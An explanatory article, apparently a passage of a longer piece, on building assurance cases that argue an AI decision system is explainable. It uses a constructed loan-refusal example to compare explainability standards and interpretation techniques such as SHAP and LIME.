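# Arguing that an AI system is explainable: interpretation techniques and the contestability of automated decisions

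## How an assurance case argues from properties to a goal

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal in a stated context. Engineers have long used assurance cases to show that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants are safe enough to operate. Researchers and regulators have more recently applied the method to artificial intelligence and to goals other than safety. One such goal is explainability, the extent to which a given audience can understand a given aspect of a system in a given context. Explainability is important when a model makes or influences a decision about a person. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know why and to dispute the decision.

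In an assurance case, a developer has to support the claim that a system is explainable by breaking it into narrower claims, finding evidence for each, and arguing that together they establish the original claim. A regulator, an auditor or the person affected can then check the narrower claims separately from the argument that connects them.

### From safety engineering to ethical goals

The first assurance cases were safety cases. In *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011), Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, traces them to several serious accidents, including those at the Windscale nuclear site, on the Piper Alpha oil platform and on the railway at Clapham. Kelly points out that the industries involved already had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes, meaning fixed rules on how to build or run something. A company could in principle obey every rule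 without showing that its own installation was safe. A safety case requires the company to show this. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid describe its purpose as arguing that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a specified context. They also noticed that engineers kept reusing the same lines of argument, so they wrote these down as templates, or argument patterns.

Early safety cases were mostly long stretches of prose, and readers struggled to find the argument in them. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, researchers there first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument directly to industrial cases. But their industrial partners needed to present the reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering technique for breaking a broad goal into smaller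 ones. The resulting Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents an argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The first users applied it inconsistently because the symbols didn't yet have fixed meanings. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis defined them and set out a step-by-step method, in which the writer states the goal and its basis, chooses a strategy for supporting the goal and states the basis for that strategy, works the strategy out in detail, and then identifies the evidence.

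The whole method rests on an idea that also comes from the thesis. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA* gives an adapted version, in which an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. The need for an argument is easier to overlook, but test results don't establish any particular claim until someone explains which claim each result supports and why.

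The notation spread widely. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, automotive, nuclear, air, medical, oil and gas, and defence as industries that now use safety cases, and names GSN as the most common notation for them. The University of York cites a software supplier's report that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, though York wrote its account for a national assessment of research and so is not a disinterested source. Wide use is evidence that engineers and regulators find the format workable. Whether it makes systems safer is a separate question, which critics of assurance cases have raised.

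Assurance cases were extended to ethical goals out of dissatisfaction with principles. By around 2020, many AI developers had published commitments to values such as fairness and transparency. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that such principles were not binding and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer acted on them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can judge as more or less likely to be true using evidence and arguments. Their report collects ways to produce such evidence, including third-party audits and research on interpretability (how far a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs).

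In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) thought that mechanisms of this kind were useful individually but disorganised as a set, and that an argument would give each one a purpose. They proposed "ethical assurance", which uses the safety engineers' method but makes the top-level goal a normative claim, for instance that a system is fair or explainable. They did not treat all such goals as part of safety because safety goals can leave out things people care about. For example, a power station can run safely and reliably and still pollute its surroundings.

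Ethical goals bring a further difficulty, because a principle such as respect for autonomy does not settle what a project team should do. Burr and Leslie accept this, and compare two chatbots, one for teaching children and one for assessing people with mental health disorders, for which the same principle means very different things. They treat a principle as a starting point, which the team then specifies for its own project together with the people the project affects. That seems right, but it adds a stage at which a case can go wrong. Anyone writing an explainability case has to defend a reading of "explainable" before any evidence can count for or against the case, and a developer has an interest in choosing a reading that its system already satisfies. Burr and Leslie rely on stakeholder participation to guard against this. They also concede that such arguments are defeasible, meaning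 that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable when the team drew it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the method in *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO divides an assurance case into top-level normative goals, claims about the properties a system needs to meet those goals, arguments, and evidence. Its goals are fairness, responsibility, safety and performance, and beneficial impact. Explainability is not on the list because the ICO uses the assurance case itself to explain to others how an organisation designed and governed its system. A decision recipient might get a plain summary, while auditors get the full argument and the sensitive evidence. An applicant could therefore receive a good summary of why a lender's system is fair and still not know why the lender refused her. The ICO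 is reviewing the guidance following the Data (Use and Access) Act, so its text may change.

### The parts of a case and what may support what

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform is a free, open-source tool for building such cases. According to the government case study *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, developed it with the University of York. The TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes a tool for drawing cases, training modules, and a library where teams can publish their cases for others to read and adapt.

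In the TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide*, the developers define four kinds of element and restrict how a user may connect them:

| Element | What it is | What may support it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | The top-level statement that the case sets out to justify | Strategies, property claims |
| Strategy | A note on how the author breaks a claim into smaller ones | Property claims |
| Property claim | A narrower, testable statement about the system or the project that built it | Further property claims, strategies, evidence |
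| Evidence | Test results, audits, surveys, certificates and similar material | Nothing |

In the Alan Turing Institute's method, evidence can attach only to a property claim. A goal such as "the system is explainable" is too broad for any single test to support or challenge, so the author must first state a more specific claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls every claim a "goal", whatever its level, and allows evidence to be attached to any of them. The Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* explains that the method's developers deliberately gave up some of that flexibility to make it easier to use for people who are not safety engineers.

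Strategies are optional. A strategy such as "argument over the needs of developers, users and regulators" helps a reader see how the author divided up the problem, but the claims beneath it must support the goal on their own. The TEA Platform's draft *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (2024) even bars a strategy from including anything that affects the argument's validity.

Context sets the conditions under which a claim holds, such as who uses the system, where, in which version, and under which rules. The developers give the example of an aircraft, which nobody can argue is safe without saying whether a qualified pilot is flying it, where, and in what weather. An author can attach context, assumptions and justifications to a goal claim, a strategy or a property claim, but not to evidence. Assumptions are statements the author takes as true without evidence, and justifications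 explain why a claim or strategy belongs in the case.

Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's rules for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), an author who places claims A and B under claim G asserts that A and B, if both true, are sufficient to establish G. The two links count as one indivisible inference, so the author does not have to maintain that either claim alone gives any particular amount of support. The Working Group states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and that readers must judge for themselves whether the support is adequate.

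A critic can therefore deny one of the lower claims, challenge the evidence for it, or accept every lower claim but deny that they are enough to establish the higher one. Assurance engineers call any such reason for doubt a defeater. Someone who checks only the evidence will miss defeaters of the third kind.

Under the TEA Platform's test, a property claim is useful only if evidence could bear on it and it could conceivably be wrong. The platform's glossary lists relevance, reliability and sufficiency as the criteria for evidence. Relevance matters even for one of the guide's own examples of good evidence, a survey in which 87% of a representative sample of 200 users were satisfied with the quality of the explanations they received. The survey would be decent evidence that users were satisfied but weak evidence that they understood the explanations, since people can be pleased with an explanation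 they have misunderstood.

### "The outputs are explainable"

The Turing Institute teaches the method with a goal claim about explainability, in one version that the outputs of a system are explainable to users. The example is meant to be inadequate. The Alan Turing Institute lists four questions that the claim leaves open:

- To whom are the outputs explainable, experts or lay people?
- Which techniques allow users to interpret the outcomes?
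- Can a user who is not satisfied with an automated explanation contest the decision?
- Does the system present any information about the uncertainty of its predictions?

Context can settle much of the first question. The Alan Turing Institute compares a system that healthcare professionals use to triage patients in a hospital with one that patients use through a smartphone app. Both systems can have the same goal claim, but the evidence needed to support it is quite different.

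The third question looks out of place because it concerns what somebody can do about a decision, while the others concern what somebody can know about a system. In the earlier *Components of an Assurance Case*, the corresponding question was who can get information about the system's design if an automated explanation does not satisfy them. A right to contest goes further than access to information, because it means that somebody at the organisation may have to change the outcome.

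The platform's simplest worked example does not address this question. In it, the Alan Turing Institute uses three property claims to support the claim that trained professionals can explain a system. These are that user training is sufficient to interpret the system's behaviour, that the model is intrinsically interpretable, and that accessible documentation helps users to form explanations. The evidence consists of details of the training, details of the model's architecture, and the documentation itself. This is fine as an illustration of the format, but the argument is thin, because a description of a training course shows that the course exists, not that it is sufficient. The example also leaves out the people the professionals use the system on, so a hospital or bank could complete it without giving patients or borrowers an explanation.

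### A constructed loan refusal

The following example is constructed; no real lender, model or applicant stands behind it. The lender uses a logistic regression, one of the simplest models for turning several inputs into a probability. The model first computes a score, z:

z = −0.8 + 0.05 × income − 2 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros, the debt ratio measures how indebted the applicant is, and missed payments are those on the applicant's record. A second formula turns the score into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1:

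probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The lender approves an application when the probability is above 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above 0.

The applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and 2 recorded missed payments. Her income adds 2.0 to the score, her debt ratio subtracts 1.0 and her missed payments subtract 1.6, so z = −0.8 + 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.6 = −1.4. The probability is about 0.20, and the lender refuses her. The model uses the number of missed payments in the lender's records, whether or not it is correct.

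As models go, this one hides very little. Anyone with the formula and the three inputs can reproduce the 0.20 on a pocket calculator, and an auditor would have little trouble calling it interpretable. But the applicant may have nothing except a letter, and the lender's goal claim is about people in her position: "refusals are explainable to the applicants refused". That wording already answers the question "to whom", and it narrows the subject from all the system's outputs to the refusals. The context is that most applicants have no training in statistics. Under the goal the lender places four property claims:

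| | Property claim | Evidence the lender might offer |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | An interpretation technique makes the model's behaviour understandable | The formula itself, or the results of a tool that analyses the model |
| P2 | The explanations are faithful | Tests that compare the explanations with what the model actually computes |
| P3 | Applicants understand them | A comprehension test with real applicants |
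| P4 | Applicants can contest a refusal given the explanation they received | Records of challenges, reviews and changed decisions |

An interpretation technique is any method that makes a model's behaviour understandable, whether by keeping the model simple from the start or by analysing it afterwards. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does. Contesting a refusal means challenging it and having somebody review it and, if it is wrong, change it.

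P1 and P4 address two of the Turing Institute's four questions. P2 and P3 address none of them, but the goal seems to need both, since a false or incomprehensible explanation would leave the applicant no better off. No property claim addresses the question about uncertainty. The lender could tell the applicant that her probability was 0.20, but she would not know from that number how far to trust the model that produced it, so a reviewer could fairly ask for a fifth claim.

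The four claims also concern different things. P1 and P2 are about the model and the explanations the lender derives from it, so a data scientist could test both without involving applicants. P3 is about applicants, and only they can supply the evidence for it. P4 depends on how the lender runs its business. Suppose that the lender sends an applicant the formula with her own numbers filled in, that she follows every step, and that no member of staff has the authority to change the result. P1, P2 and P3 then hold, at least for her, but P4 is false. A lender that includes P4 in its case can't reply that she has a good explanation and a separate grievance about procedures, because it has presented her ability to contest the refusal as part of what makes the refusal explainable.

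## What an explainability goal claims and which properties support it

Whether the lender has chosen the right four property claims depends on what "explainable" means in its goal claim, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that only 56 defined explainability, even implicitly. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) repeats an earlier complaint that the field lacks a definitive definition that engineers can apply.

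### Explainable to whom, and about what

The most useful definition for an assurance case comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that specifies what a system must do and how well. Kohl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, treated explainability as a quality that a customer can request, like usability or security. They thought people who demand it often leave the details unclear. According to *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements*, they proposed a sentence template that accounts for an explanation's target and context.

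Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, built on that work. They collected 229 papers from several disciplines, compared the definitions in them, and discussed the results with six philosophers and psychologists. The definitions differed mostly in what was to be explained, to whom, by whom and in what circumstances, so the researchers made each of these a variable. They define a system S as explainable in an aspect X, to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer E enables A to understand X in C by giving A a body of information I.

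The aspect could be the system's reasoning, its internal parameters, its predictive accuracy or the criteria behind one decision. The context includes time pressure and what is at stake. Chazette and colleagues count loan officers among a system's users and loan applicants among the "affected parties", and they describe regulators as watchdogs. The lender's goal claim changes a good deal from one audience to another:

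| | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | Why the lender refused her | When the model's probabilities deserve trust | How the model treats applicants in general, and how the lender built it |
| Context | At home with a letter, without training in statistics | At work, with a few minutes for each application | Several weeks, with access to records and staff |
| Explainer | The letter, or someone on the telephone | A training course and notes on the screen | The team that built the model |
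| Information | Her three inputs and what each did to her score | The kinds of applicant for which the model often errs | The formula, test results, data sources and reasons for the 0.5 threshold |

If the lender sends all three people the formula, the auditor can start work. The loan officer can check the arithmetic but still can't tell when to distrust the result, and the applicant may not understand the exponent. Evidence for one version of the goal claim therefore gives little support to the others.

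An explanation that helps one audience can also harm another. Chazette and colleagues list 57 qualities of a system that explainability may affect, some for the worse. Explanations can expose trade secrets, help people game a system, or lead users to agree with wrong suggestions. A loan officer who reads a persuasive reason for a refusal may be less likely to notice an error in the applicant's record.

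The definition requires an explainer but leaves unclear whether the explainer has to explain anything to anyone in practice. A lender might point to a data scientist who could make any refusal clear to any applicant in ten minutes but who never speaks to applicants. An assurance case should rule out that reading by making its claims about the explanations people receive.

The other is the word "understand". Chazette and colleagues chose it partly because researchers can measure understanding, for instance with questionnaires. But if the lender's letter is false, applicants can answer every question about it correctly and still be wrong about why they were refused. The lender therefore needs P2, that the explanations are faithful, as well as P3, that applicants understand them. P4 does not follow from the definition, so a lender that puts contestability under the goal is using a broader definition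 of explainability.

### Interpretability, transparency, outcome and process

Writers on assurance define interpretability and explainability in incompatible ways. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, a guide for digital mental health technologies, interpretability is the component of explainability that concerns whether developers or users can understand an algorithm's inner workings. Explainability is an ability to communicate between people, as when a clinician answers a patient's questions, and statistical techniques help with it much less than with interpretability. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) instead uses interpretability as the broad term. It calls a model "transparent" if it is simple enough for a person to follow, and "explainable" if someone can find out the reasons for its decisions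 by analysing or approximating it afterwards.

The lender's logistic regression is transparent in Ward and Habli's sense and has no need of their kind of explainability. In the Turing Institute's sense it is interpretable and may still fail to be explainable to the applicant. (The Turing Institute's usage is the one adopted here.)

Transparency has another meaning in international standards, where a system is transparent if stakeholders receive appropriate information about it. This definition requires disclosure but not comprehension, so a lender that publishes its formula, data sources and error rates counts as transparent even if no applicant understands them.

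The Turing Institute also distinguishes between outcome-based and process-based explanations. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision in everyday language, while a process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. For the applicant, an outcome-based explanation would include the fact that two recorded missed payments lowered her score by 1.6. A process-based explanation would cover who chose the three inputs, which past loans the lender learned from, and why the lender set the threshold at 0.5.

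Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. If the applicant never missed a payment, the outcome-based explanation gives her a chance to spot the error, while an account of the lender's data-checking policy would probably reassure her wrongly. If the weight on missed payments comes from a bad sample of past loans, the explanation of her refusal will not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic is correct. The lender's goal claim is about outcomes, and none of P1 to P4 concerns how the lender built the model.

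### The NIST principles and the ISO/IEC specification

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), split explainability into requirements that can fail separately:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
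- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in conditions that suit its design, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unreadable explanation satisfies it. Phillips and colleagues address quality in two other principles, meaningful and explanation accuracy. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. If the applicant's two missed payments are a clerical error, "your missed payments took 1.6 off your score" is an accurate explanation of a decision based on a mistake.

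Accuracy and meaning can conflict. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who would describe a finding in detail to a colleague and much more simply to an undergraduate. They therefore want measures of explanation accuracy to allow for different levels of detail. That is sensible, but it lets a developer describe an omission as a simplification. A letter that mentions only missed payments is simple and true, but it leaves out the debt ratio, which lowered the score by another 1.0.

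Unlike the other three principles, the knowledge limits principle is defined by when the system should operate, although NIST's diagram presents it as a property of explanations. If a clerk types 40,000 for the applicant's income where the lender's formula expects 40, a system that met the principle would decline to answer. The lender's formula has no such limits, so it produces a score of 1,996.6 and a probability of repayment indistinguishable from 1.

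The explanation principle roughly matches P1 in the lender's case, the explanation accuracy principle matches P2, and the meaningful principle matches P3. The knowledge limits principle comes closest to the missing claim about uncertainty. None of the four principles gives anyone a way to challenge a decision, so P4 has no counterpart.

The more recent guidance is technical specification TS 6254, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in September 2025. Like NIST, ISO/IEC (2025) make explainability depend on the audience, defining it by whether "a given human audience" can comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Their additions to NIST's guidance are mostly practical. They set out objectives for each kind of stakeholder, including users, auditors and "AI subjects" (decision subjects, in the terms used here), cover explainability from a system's inception to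 its retirement, and classify the available methods.

The draft ISO/IEC (2025) circulated that March distinguishes two things an explanation can express, and the distinction bears directly on P2. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A *justification* is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it had any part in the system's reasoning.

That is a looser standard than NIST's explanation accuracy. Suppose the lender has an old written policy of refusing anyone with two missed payments, and quotes it in the letter. The policy is sufficient for a refusal, so it is a justification, but the model does not follow it. An applicant with the same debt ratio and missed payments but an income of 80 would score 0.6, and the lender would approve her. The quoted policy would lead people to expect a refusal, so it lacks what the draft calls *behavioural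 accuracy*, which requires the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect to match the system's actual decisions. An explainability case should therefore state whether it promises rationales or justifications, because an applicant who wants to dispute the refusal needs to know which she has received.

### Four argument patterns

Principles of this kind don't tell a project team how to arrange its claims. Argument patterns do, and four of them bear on explainability.

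Ward and Habli's pattern is the narrowest. Its goal claim is that a machine learning model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, usually as part of a larger safety case. The team supports this claim by arguing that the project uses the right method, in the right context (the right time, setting and audience), and in the right format. The team first has to ask why the project needs interpretability. A clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while investigators of a self-driving car may need one only after an incident.

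The Turing Institute's pattern for digital mental health drew on Ward and Habli's work and on workshops with stakeholders, including people who had used such technologies. It moves from process-based and outcome-based explanations to four arguments about transparency and accountability, responsible project governance, informed and autonomous decision-making, and sustainable impact.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Explainability Argument Pattern*, a working draft from 2024, concerns digital twins in healthcare. A digital twin is a computer model that represents a particular real thing, such as a patient, and takes in data about it. The pattern's goal claim is that the twin's outputs are explainable to patients in a clinic where a trained professional explains them. The pattern has five strategies: communication method, patient understanding, user training, adequate scope of explanations, and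 transparency. About 45 researchers and developers of digital twins helped write this draft and two others, according to the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. Reviewers are instructed to assume that many relevant property claims are missing.

*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) presents the fourth pattern, PRAISE. Its top-level goal is to show that using a system in a given context is ethically acceptable, rather than that the system is explainable. A use is ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably object to it. The principles of justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for human autonomy support this claim. A fifth principle, transparency, assists the other four and covers the assurance process as well as the system.

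The table gives the place of each property in each pattern:

| Pattern | Interpretation techniques | Accuracy of explanations | Audience understanding | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and Habli | Right method | Right method, as fidelity to the model | Right format | Absent |
| Alan Turing Institute, mental health | Responsible project governance, as a sub-argument over interpretability | No argument of its own | Responsible project governance, as a sub-argument over accessible communication | Informed and autonomous decision-making |
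| Alan Turing Institute, digital twins | Adequate scope of explanations | Adequate scope of explanations | Patient understanding, with a check on it under transparency | Transparency |
| Porter and colleagues | No principle of its own; transparency is nearest | No principle of its own | No principle of its own | No principle of its own |

PRAISE looks empty in this table because it treats explanation as a means to ends such as justice and autonomy. A lender following it might argue that refusals don't fall unfairly on one group, and would need transparency so that somebody could check. How much an applicant should learn about her own refusal would depend on what justice or autonomy requires. An advantage of this approach is that the lender has to consider what an explanation is for, which is partly assumed in the other patterns. A drawback is that the lender could complete much of the case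 without improving the applicant's refusal letter.

### Properties of the model, the explanation, the audience and the organisation

Like the lender's four claims, the claims in these patterns concern different things, which the patterns' grouping by theme can hide.

Some claims are about the **model**. The digital twin draft specifies either an intrinsically interpretable statistical model, such as logistic regression, or techniques that make a more complex model interpretable afterwards. The lender's model easily meets this requirement. But the draft also specifies clinically relevant and meaningful features under one strategy, and features that are intelligible to patients under another. These are separate claims about the same inputs, since "debt ratio" means something definite to a loan officer and perhaps nothing to the applicant.

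Ward and Habli's own example shows how much depends on the chosen aspect. They apply their pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease, in which one neural network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians can see the map, and the two steps resemble their usual procedure. Ward and Habli conclude that the system's logic is transparent to clinicians, although nobody has interpreted either network. This seems right about the order of the steps, but it would not support the claim that clinicians understand why the first network drew a particular boundary.

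Claims about the **explanation** concern its faithfulness. Ward and Habli require a level of fidelity suited to the context, and insist that satisfying the audience is not enough. In the retinal case they consider the fidelity claim met by definition, since the explanation of the system's logic is the logic itself. The digital twin draft has one claim that requires consistent and reliable methods for deriving explanations, and another that requires the methods to represent the underlying architecture. A method that gives the same wrong account every time could meet the first claim but not the second. In the mental health guide, the Turing Institute writes that accountability needs a valid and accurate explanation, yet none of the pattern's four arguments is about accuracy. A team that followed the pattern's headings closely could leave out P2.

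Understanding is a property of the **audience**, and the digital twin draft treats it in most detail. It separates patients by age, cultural background and education, and calls for a mechanism to assess their understanding after an explanation. Some of its claims are weak. For example, "The outputs are explainable to patients through written reports" restates the goal claim and adds a method, so it needs as much support as the goal claim did. The researchers and developers who co-wrote the draft were also not part of the audience it describes. Because a professional explains the outputs, the patient's understanding depends partly on that professional's training, which the draft covers in a separate strategy. A lender that sends only a letter has no such professional to rely on.

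The remaining claims are about whether the **organisation** trains its staff, keeps an audit trail, and lets people contest decisions. Both Turing patterns include contestability, but they place it under different goals and so require different things. In the mental health pattern, it supports autonomous decision-making, and the emphasis is on users being able to challenge an outcome as well as have it explained. In the digital twin draft, it comes under transparency, and the claim is that mechanisms exist to support it. A lender could claim to have such a mechanism even if nobody read the messages sent to its appeals address. P4 requires more, since its evidence includes reviews and changed decisions.

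The sustainable impact argument in the mental health pattern adds a requirement that takes time to test. The Turing Institute compares explanations to excuses for being late, which stop working if the person keeps arriving late. If the lender keeps telling applicants that a faulty record caused their refusal but never repairs its records, its explanations will lose their value even if each letter is accurate.

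Evidence for these claims also goes out of date for different reasons. Retraining the model could undermine the evidence for P1 and P2, and rewriting the letter could undermine the evidence for P2 and P3. A new group of customers might understand the same letter less well, which affects only P3. Closing the lender's review team would make only P4 false.

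## Interpretation techniques and what each one shows

P1 is the claim that an interpretation technique makes the model's behaviour understandable, but it doesn't specify which technique or which behaviour. The lender chose a model simple enough to read, but it could also have supported P1 by keeping a complicated model and analysing it afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much using a readable model reduces accuracy. The techniques for analysing complicated models show different things, so the lender can't swap one for another and keep the same claim.

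### Models that a person can read

The lender's logistic regression is a linear model, so each input has a fixed weight and the score is the sum of the weighted inputs. A reader can tell from the formula alone that a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 0.8 points, as much as 16,000 euros of income raises it.

A short decision tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether they have missed two or more payments and, if so, whether they earn over 70,000 euros. Anyone can trace one applicant's path through it. A tree can also make missed payments matter more for some applicants than for others, which the lender's formula can't do. An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

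z = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(missed payments)

The lender could print the three curves on one page. They might show that the first missed payment counts against an applicant more than the fourth, and that extra income stops helping above a certain level.

A simple form doesn't guarantee that people can follow the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. A property claim should therefore give the model's size as well as its type, as in "the model has three inputs with fixed weights" rather than "the model is linear".

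Many researchers who developed techniques for analysing complicated models thought readable models were usually less accurate. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) thought that developers usually sacrifice accuracy to keep a model compact enough to understand, especially when it handles text or images.

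Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her argument is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning, like income. She wrote that logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks on such data once it has been prepared properly. She criticised a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart contains no data and its axes have no units.

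Rudin's best evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding errors in the data, and trying again. Its most accurate models used few inputs. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. She adds that long forms are more likely to contain clerical errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 3% for the lender's three inputs.

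Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own work. She accepts that some high-stakes applications might need a black box, although she had not come across one, and that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Rudin and the other researchers disagree partly about what to compare. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out the improvements people can make to the data after reading a model, and Rudin thinks these improvements often matter more than the choice of algorithm. Still, for a lender with 100,000 applications, accuracy one percentage point lower would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions.

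In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) support part of Rudin's case. They argue that the same data always support many models with almost identical performance, and that developers can choose among them on other grounds, including interpretability. If one of those models is readable, developers can choose it with almost no loss of performance, but having many good models doesn't guarantee that any of them is simple.

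The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* advises that standards for justifying credit decisions largely dictate fully transparent models. A lender that still wants a black box should first make a serious attempt to build a good readable model, then compare the two on its own loan applications. That comparison would be better evidence than a general claim for or against black boxes.

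### Dividing the score among the inputs

The lender doesn't need to analyse its model afterwards, but the model is useful for trying out the techniques because we can compare each result with the formula and see what the result leaves out. Suppose an analyst can submit applications and see the outputs but can't see the formula.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a form of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share of the output. Lundberg and Lee based it on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In SHAP, the inputs are the participants, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

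The analyst starts with the average score, as if nothing were known about the applicant, then reveals her inputs one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. An input's effect may depend on which others the analyst has already revealed, so the calculation averages over every possible order. For input i, the result is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

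M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to the weight times the applicant's difference from the average. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 0.5 missed payments, which gives a reference score of 0.7:

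| Input | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.05 × (40 − 50) | −0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.5 | 0.3 | −2 × (0.5 − 0.3) | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 × (2 − 0.5) | −1.2 |

The contributions take the score from 0.7 to the applicant's −1.4. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the starting point as the model's constant, −0.8 here, but contributions measured from the averages only add up to her score if they start from 0.7.)

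The order in which the inputs are revealed does not affect these numbers, but it does affect the contributions if the analyst explains the probability instead of the score. Each input is set to its average until it is revealed, which gives a starting probability of 0.668. Revealing the missed payments lowers the probability by 0.29 if they come first and by 0.25 if they come last. Averaged over all six orders, the contributions are −0.275 for missed payments, −0.109 for income and −0.086 for the debt ratio, which together bring the probability down to 0.198.

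In the income row, the applicant's income adds 2.0 to her score under the formula but subtracts 0.5 under SHAP. Both values are correct, because the formula measures from an income of zero and SHAP measures from the average income. If the lender used a poorer reference group with an average income of 35, her SHAP value for income would be +0.25. A lender that tells her that her income counted against her should therefore also tell her whose income it was compared with.

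Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The attributions must add up to the model's output. A missing input must receive zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. The proof doesn't determine which reference group to use or how to estimate the score when some inputs are unknown.

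Correlated inputs make that estimate difficult. Suppose applicants with a debt ratio of 0.5 have missed one payment on average. Learning the applicant's debt ratio first would then lower the expected score by 0.8, 0.4 for the debt itself and 0.4 for the missed payments that usually accompany it. SHAP would attribute part of the effect of missed payments to debt. Analysts often avoid this by treating the inputs as independent, but they then average over combinations that may rarely occur. The ICO's *Annexe 3* lists the independence assumption among SHAP's significant limitations. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, likewise argues that a key assumption behind SHAP and similar tools distorts their explanations.

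LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also gives each input a number, but the number means something else. The analyst creates many altered versions of the application, obtains the model's output for each, and gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. The analyst then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results. In Ribeiro and colleagues' notation, LIME chooses the simple model g that gives the lowest value of:

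L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, L measures how badly g approximates f near the applicant x, and Ω penalizes complexity. The weight πₓ falls with distance D, for example as exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

If the analyst applied LIME to the lender's scores, it would recover the weights 0.05, −2 and −0.8, because the score is linear. If she applied it to the predicted repayment probabilities in a very small neighbourhood around the applicant, it would give a drop of about 0.127 for each missed payment. This is the slope of the logistic curve at the applicant's position, 0.198 × 0.802, multiplied by 0.8.

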